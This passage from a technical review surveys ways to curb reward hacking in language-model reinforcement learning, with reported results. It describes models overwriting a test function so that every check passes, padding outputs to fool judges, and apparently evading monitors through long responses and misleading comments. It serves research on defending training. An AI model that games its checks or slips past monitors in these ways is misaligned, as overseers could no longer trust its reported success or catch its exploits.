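Designers can also block these shortcuts without changing the reward formula. They can change what the model is able to write, how each update changes the model, which attempts it learns from, what the prompt tells it, or the order of the training problems. The most dependable measures either make an easily earned reward term unnecessary or add information about which answers are right. Measures that only restrain the updates have worked less consistently.

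### Enforcing the format instead of rewarding it

If software guarantees the format, the reward doesn't need a format term. Constrained decoding does this while the model writes. Before each token, the software identifies which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, a model that has to write a JSON object cannot leave out the opening brace.

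A common worry is that this harms reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking invalid tokens does no harm by itself. Suppose the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. Then

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

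No Z is above 1, so the constraint never makes the correct answer less likely. If the model puts 20% of its probability on invalid tokens at one step, the constraint makes the correct answer 1.25 times as likely.

Their experiments support this. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. With the reasoning held fixed, restricting the final answer to four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Ruling out impossible answers, such as those of the wrong length, helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone.

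The proof doesn't cover a format that leaves no room for reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on short problems and forced them to write only a JSON object containing the answer. Compared with asking for JSON in the prompt, this raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers written without the constraint were malformed, so correct answers that software could use fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, though, usable correct answers fell by 15.3 percentage points.

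Some of this loss may come from stopping early. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar determines where the output ends as well as which tokens it may contain. A comparison between free and tightly constrained responses therefore also reflects a difference in how much the model can write.

Ray's most striking result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries with 91.5% accuracy when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. But every entry was valid even without enforcement, so a constraint that allowed those same entries would have had almost nothing to block. The drop might be due to different prompts, or to a decoder that was stricter about spacing and field order than the validity check was. A developer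 who monitored only validity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, doing this in a single response added fewer than 15 tokens, while formatting the answer in a second model call nearly doubled the token count.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) also uses constrained decoding during training. The model samples every rollout under the constraint, so all rollouts are valid and differences in reward reflect only their content. The reward combines two scores from a frozen copy of the model: how likely the output is given the input, and how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, including naming the people and places in a text, Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 9.8 points over the same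 models without this training.

Training on either score alone could make a model worse than no training at all, because each score favours a different kind of degenerate output. Enforcing the format therefore leaves the rest of the reward open to gaming, and a model can still put a guess inside a valid template. Similarly, the quadrotor's five labels ruled out malformed commands but not a poor choice among the labels.

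### Restraining the updates

GRPO's original penalty for drifting from the starting model applies whether the model is learning a shortcut or a better way to solve problems.

Gradient regularisation limits something else. The gradient records how much the average reward J would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. Training then maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that many exploits are sharp peaks in the reward. An odd layout may fool a judge, for example, while a nearly identical response does not. Penalising a long gradient steers training towards flatter regions, where the reward should be more accurate.

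*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using two different rewards. The first combined an exact check of the answer with a format term, and the second came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the true answer. The table gives test accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

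| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a drift penalty or gradient regularisation, the models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. Both measures helped, and gradient regularisation helped more. When the reward came from the exact check instead, the drift penalty slowed the smaller model's learning. Gradient regularisation raised that model's accuracy by four points while its format score fell slightly, which suggests that it reduced the influence of the easier format reward.

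The method needs a second gradient calculation, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%. The designer also has to tune γ.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a wrong solution in a flat region of the reward. They did not see this happen, but constant silence and the nine-token answer template are plausible examples of such solutions. Once every rollout in every group earns the same reward, the gradient is zero and there is nothing left to penalise.

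Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. All the runs, including the plain one, had a small drift penalty. Their method starts with brief supervised training on clean examples. It then finds the few directions in which this training changed each weight matrix most, and during reinforcement learning it keeps only the part of each update along those directions. The table shows accuracy on problems without the loophole.

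| Training | Best | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 50.9% | 39% | 0% |
| Projection, 1 direction | 52.2% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Projection, 5 directions | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| Projection, 10 directions | 54.1% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse. Projection prevented it for the two passes shown, but the runs with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of the shortcut only until about step 200. Judging by the batch size, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the last column may stop just before those runs start using the shortcut. With one direction, the model had not settled on the shortcut by step 400, but such a tight limit may prevent it from learning skills that the clean examples don't cover. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary,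 and it covers one model and one loophole.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

A monitor can flag suspicious rollouts before they affect the model. The designer can then subtract points from those rollouts or screen them, which means leaving them out of the update.

A 2025 benchmark compared the two on Qwen3-4B, using LeetCode programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The grader called a function named run_tests(), and the model could replace the real tests by writing its own version. Passing earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, about 79% of its responses passed only because they had replaced the tests.

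With a perfect monitor, penalties kept this rate near zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening was slightly weaker, probably because some rollouts solved the problem and also replaced the tests. These rollouts stayed in the update and kept reinforcing the habit. For reasons nobody has explained, the model solved more problems under both measures than one trained without the loophole.

An imperfect monitor needs a larger penalty. Suppose it catches a share d of the hacks and subtracts P points from each. A hack then earns 3.5 − dP on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5 for its format. The hack is worth less only if

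P > 3/d.

In one run, a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time and the penalty was 3 points. A hack still scored 0.8 points on average, more than a failure, and the model learned to hack. A penalty of 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1. If the monitor caught only half of the hacks, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points to deter hacking, and a correct program flagged by mistake would score far below a failed one.

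The benchmark also tested two real monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Used as a penalty, it prevented hacking in every run, although it classified only 80% of rollouts correctly. When it was used for screening, the model still learned to hack in one run. The other monitor was a language model that read the code. It was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a monitor will protect a run, because it counts false alarms and missed hacks equally.

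False alarms also hurt performance. The trained model solved fewer problems when the monitor was less accurate. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did. Reading the activations also required a fifth GPU and lengthened each run from about 3 to 3.5 hours.

Some models may have learned to evade the monitor. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the language-model monitor made many more mistakes. In another run, the hacks that the probe missed seemed to contain more comments, some of them misleading. Each pattern appeared in only one or two runs.

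### A penalty based on the model's own activations

A probe needs examples of the shortcut to learn from. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, avoided this requirement by using 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the work properly. They averaged the differences between the model's activations for the two sentences to get a "shortcut direction", then scored each rollout by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

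They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on a version of the same LeetCode loophole. If a rollout scored z standard deviations above its group's average, its reward R became

R × (1 − α × σ(z)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Rollouts with below-average scores kept their full reward. The table shows how often the trained models used the loophole when it was available, and how many test problems they solved when it was not.

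| Training | Phi: hacks | Phi: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed from activations while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Points subtracted according to z | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reward scaled down, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

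The strength of the penalty, α, mattered. With α = 1, Phi still hacked 84% of the time. A successful hack earned 3.5 points before the penalty. One that scored a standard deviation above average kept about 0.94 after it, more than the 0.5 for a program that ran but failed its tests. With α = 2, the same hack ended up with −1.6.

At that strength, even an honest solution loses all its reward if its score is slightly above average. Yet when Wu and Tang trained the models without a loophole, Phi solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way.

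Results on one model may not carry over to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A countermeasure could seem to work on such a model because the model would rarely have hacked anyway.

### Auditing some answers against the truth

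Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers, because nobody can tell from training logs which accepted answers are wrong. This limit also applies to drift penalties and gradient regularisation.

An audit supplies the missing information by determining whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues calculate which update would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the checker accepts every correct response and the audits represent the errors well, each drop in accepted errors produces an equal rise in correct responses. In a simulation, the unadjusted update at first made correct responses rarer too.

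In the digit-replacement task, auditing every accepted response produced 97.2% correct answers, only two percentage points more than auditing a quarter of them. The main drawback of auditing is the work of labeling. Rules can check digits quickly, but an expert may need an hour to audit a long medical answer. Wrong labels would also weaken the correction.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

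In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, then remove this instruction when people use the model. They hope the model learns to take the shortcut when told it may, rather than as a general habit.

The technique matters because learned shortcuts can spread to other behaviour. Wu and Tang cite earlier research, including work on Anthropic's production training, in which models that learned to game their scores later misbehaved in broader ways, such as deception. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of coding exploit and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to find exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used the unfamiliar ones in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%. When asked to find them, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so Qwen's behaviour depended much more on the instruction.

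Anthropic's researchers found that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced this spread in a larger model, but they did not measure whether the model still took the original shortcut afterwards. The 2025 benchmark measured only the original shortcut. Some inoculated runs rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly and reduced coding performance the most. A developer must already know about the loophole to write such a prompt, and could often fix the loophole instead.

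### Starting with easier problems

A curriculum can let a model earn reward from the start by solving the problems as intended. Wu and Tang's experiments show why this could help. Their models tried to replace the tests from the first steps, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about 10 steps, the models mostly went back to solving the problems. From around step 25, they again replaced the tests, now with code that always reported success.

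With easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to the exploit, while Llama solved fewer and did return to it. When Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts counted in each update, both models switched to hacking sooner. Too little reward from solving problems therefore seems to cause the switch to hacking.

A student project at Stanford tested a full curriculum on Countdown, a game in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A correct expression earned 1 point, and a wrong one in the right tags earned 0.1. Qwen2.5-0.5B started with the easiest quarter of the problems, and harder ones followed each time the average reward passed 0.6, a threshold that format credit alone could not reach. With GRPO, the curriculum raised single-try accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points, to 71.6%.

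With RLOO, a related algorithm, the same curriculum left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and this version also didn't limit the size of each update. The model repeated its reasoning and answer tags in endless loops, even after finding a correct answer. The students concluded that it had learned to collect the format credit. They cited its high training reward as evidence, though easier problems would also raise that reward.

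The paper attributes GRPO's stability to its limit on updates and its division by the standard deviation of rewards. The limit is the more plausible cause, because the division amplifies a small format credit whenever every answer is wrong. Each method was run only once, so chance may also have played a part.

A curriculum's measure of difficulty can also be flawed. *MATCH* (2026) combines a curriculum for tool calls with a gate that gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool. It updates its estimates of each problem's difficulty using the same reward, which includes a small format term outside the gate. A large format term could therefore make a problem look easier for the model than it is.

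### Matching measures to shortcuts

The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections. Several rows can apply to the same system, because a measure that blocks one shortcut usually leaves others open.

| Measure | Shortcut it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained output | Collecting a format reward without doing the task | Can harm answers if it leaves no room to reason |
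| Discrete actions | Malformed or repetitive numerical commands | Someone must design good actions |
| Gate on success | Collecting auxiliary rewards in failed attempts | Little help when success is very rare |
| Separate normalisation | One term dominating because it varies more | Can give a minor term too much influence |
| Matched F1 reward | Replying or calling tools too often | Needs reliable labels for the right moments or calls |
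| Repaired timer | Hiding work from the clock | Covers only known tricks |
| Drift penalty | Odd outputs far from the model's usual ones | Slows useful learning |
| Gradient regularisation | Fooling a judge with unusual layouts | Sometimes only delays collapse |
| Projection onto clean directions | A loophole that the clean examples don't contain | Needs clean examples and may restrict learning |
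| Penalty for flagged rollouts | Known exploits, such as replacing tests | False alarms reduce performance; models may evade the monitor |
| Screening of flagged rollouts | The same exploits | Missed cases can take over |
| Penalty on a shortcut direction | Exploits without labelled examples | Incomplete, and tested only on small models |
| Audits against true labels | Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Cost and accuracy of the labels |
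| Inoculation prompting | Spread of a shortcut to other behaviour | Unreliable against the shortcut itself |
| Curriculum | Turning to shortcuts when honest success is rare | Needs a sound measure of difficulty |
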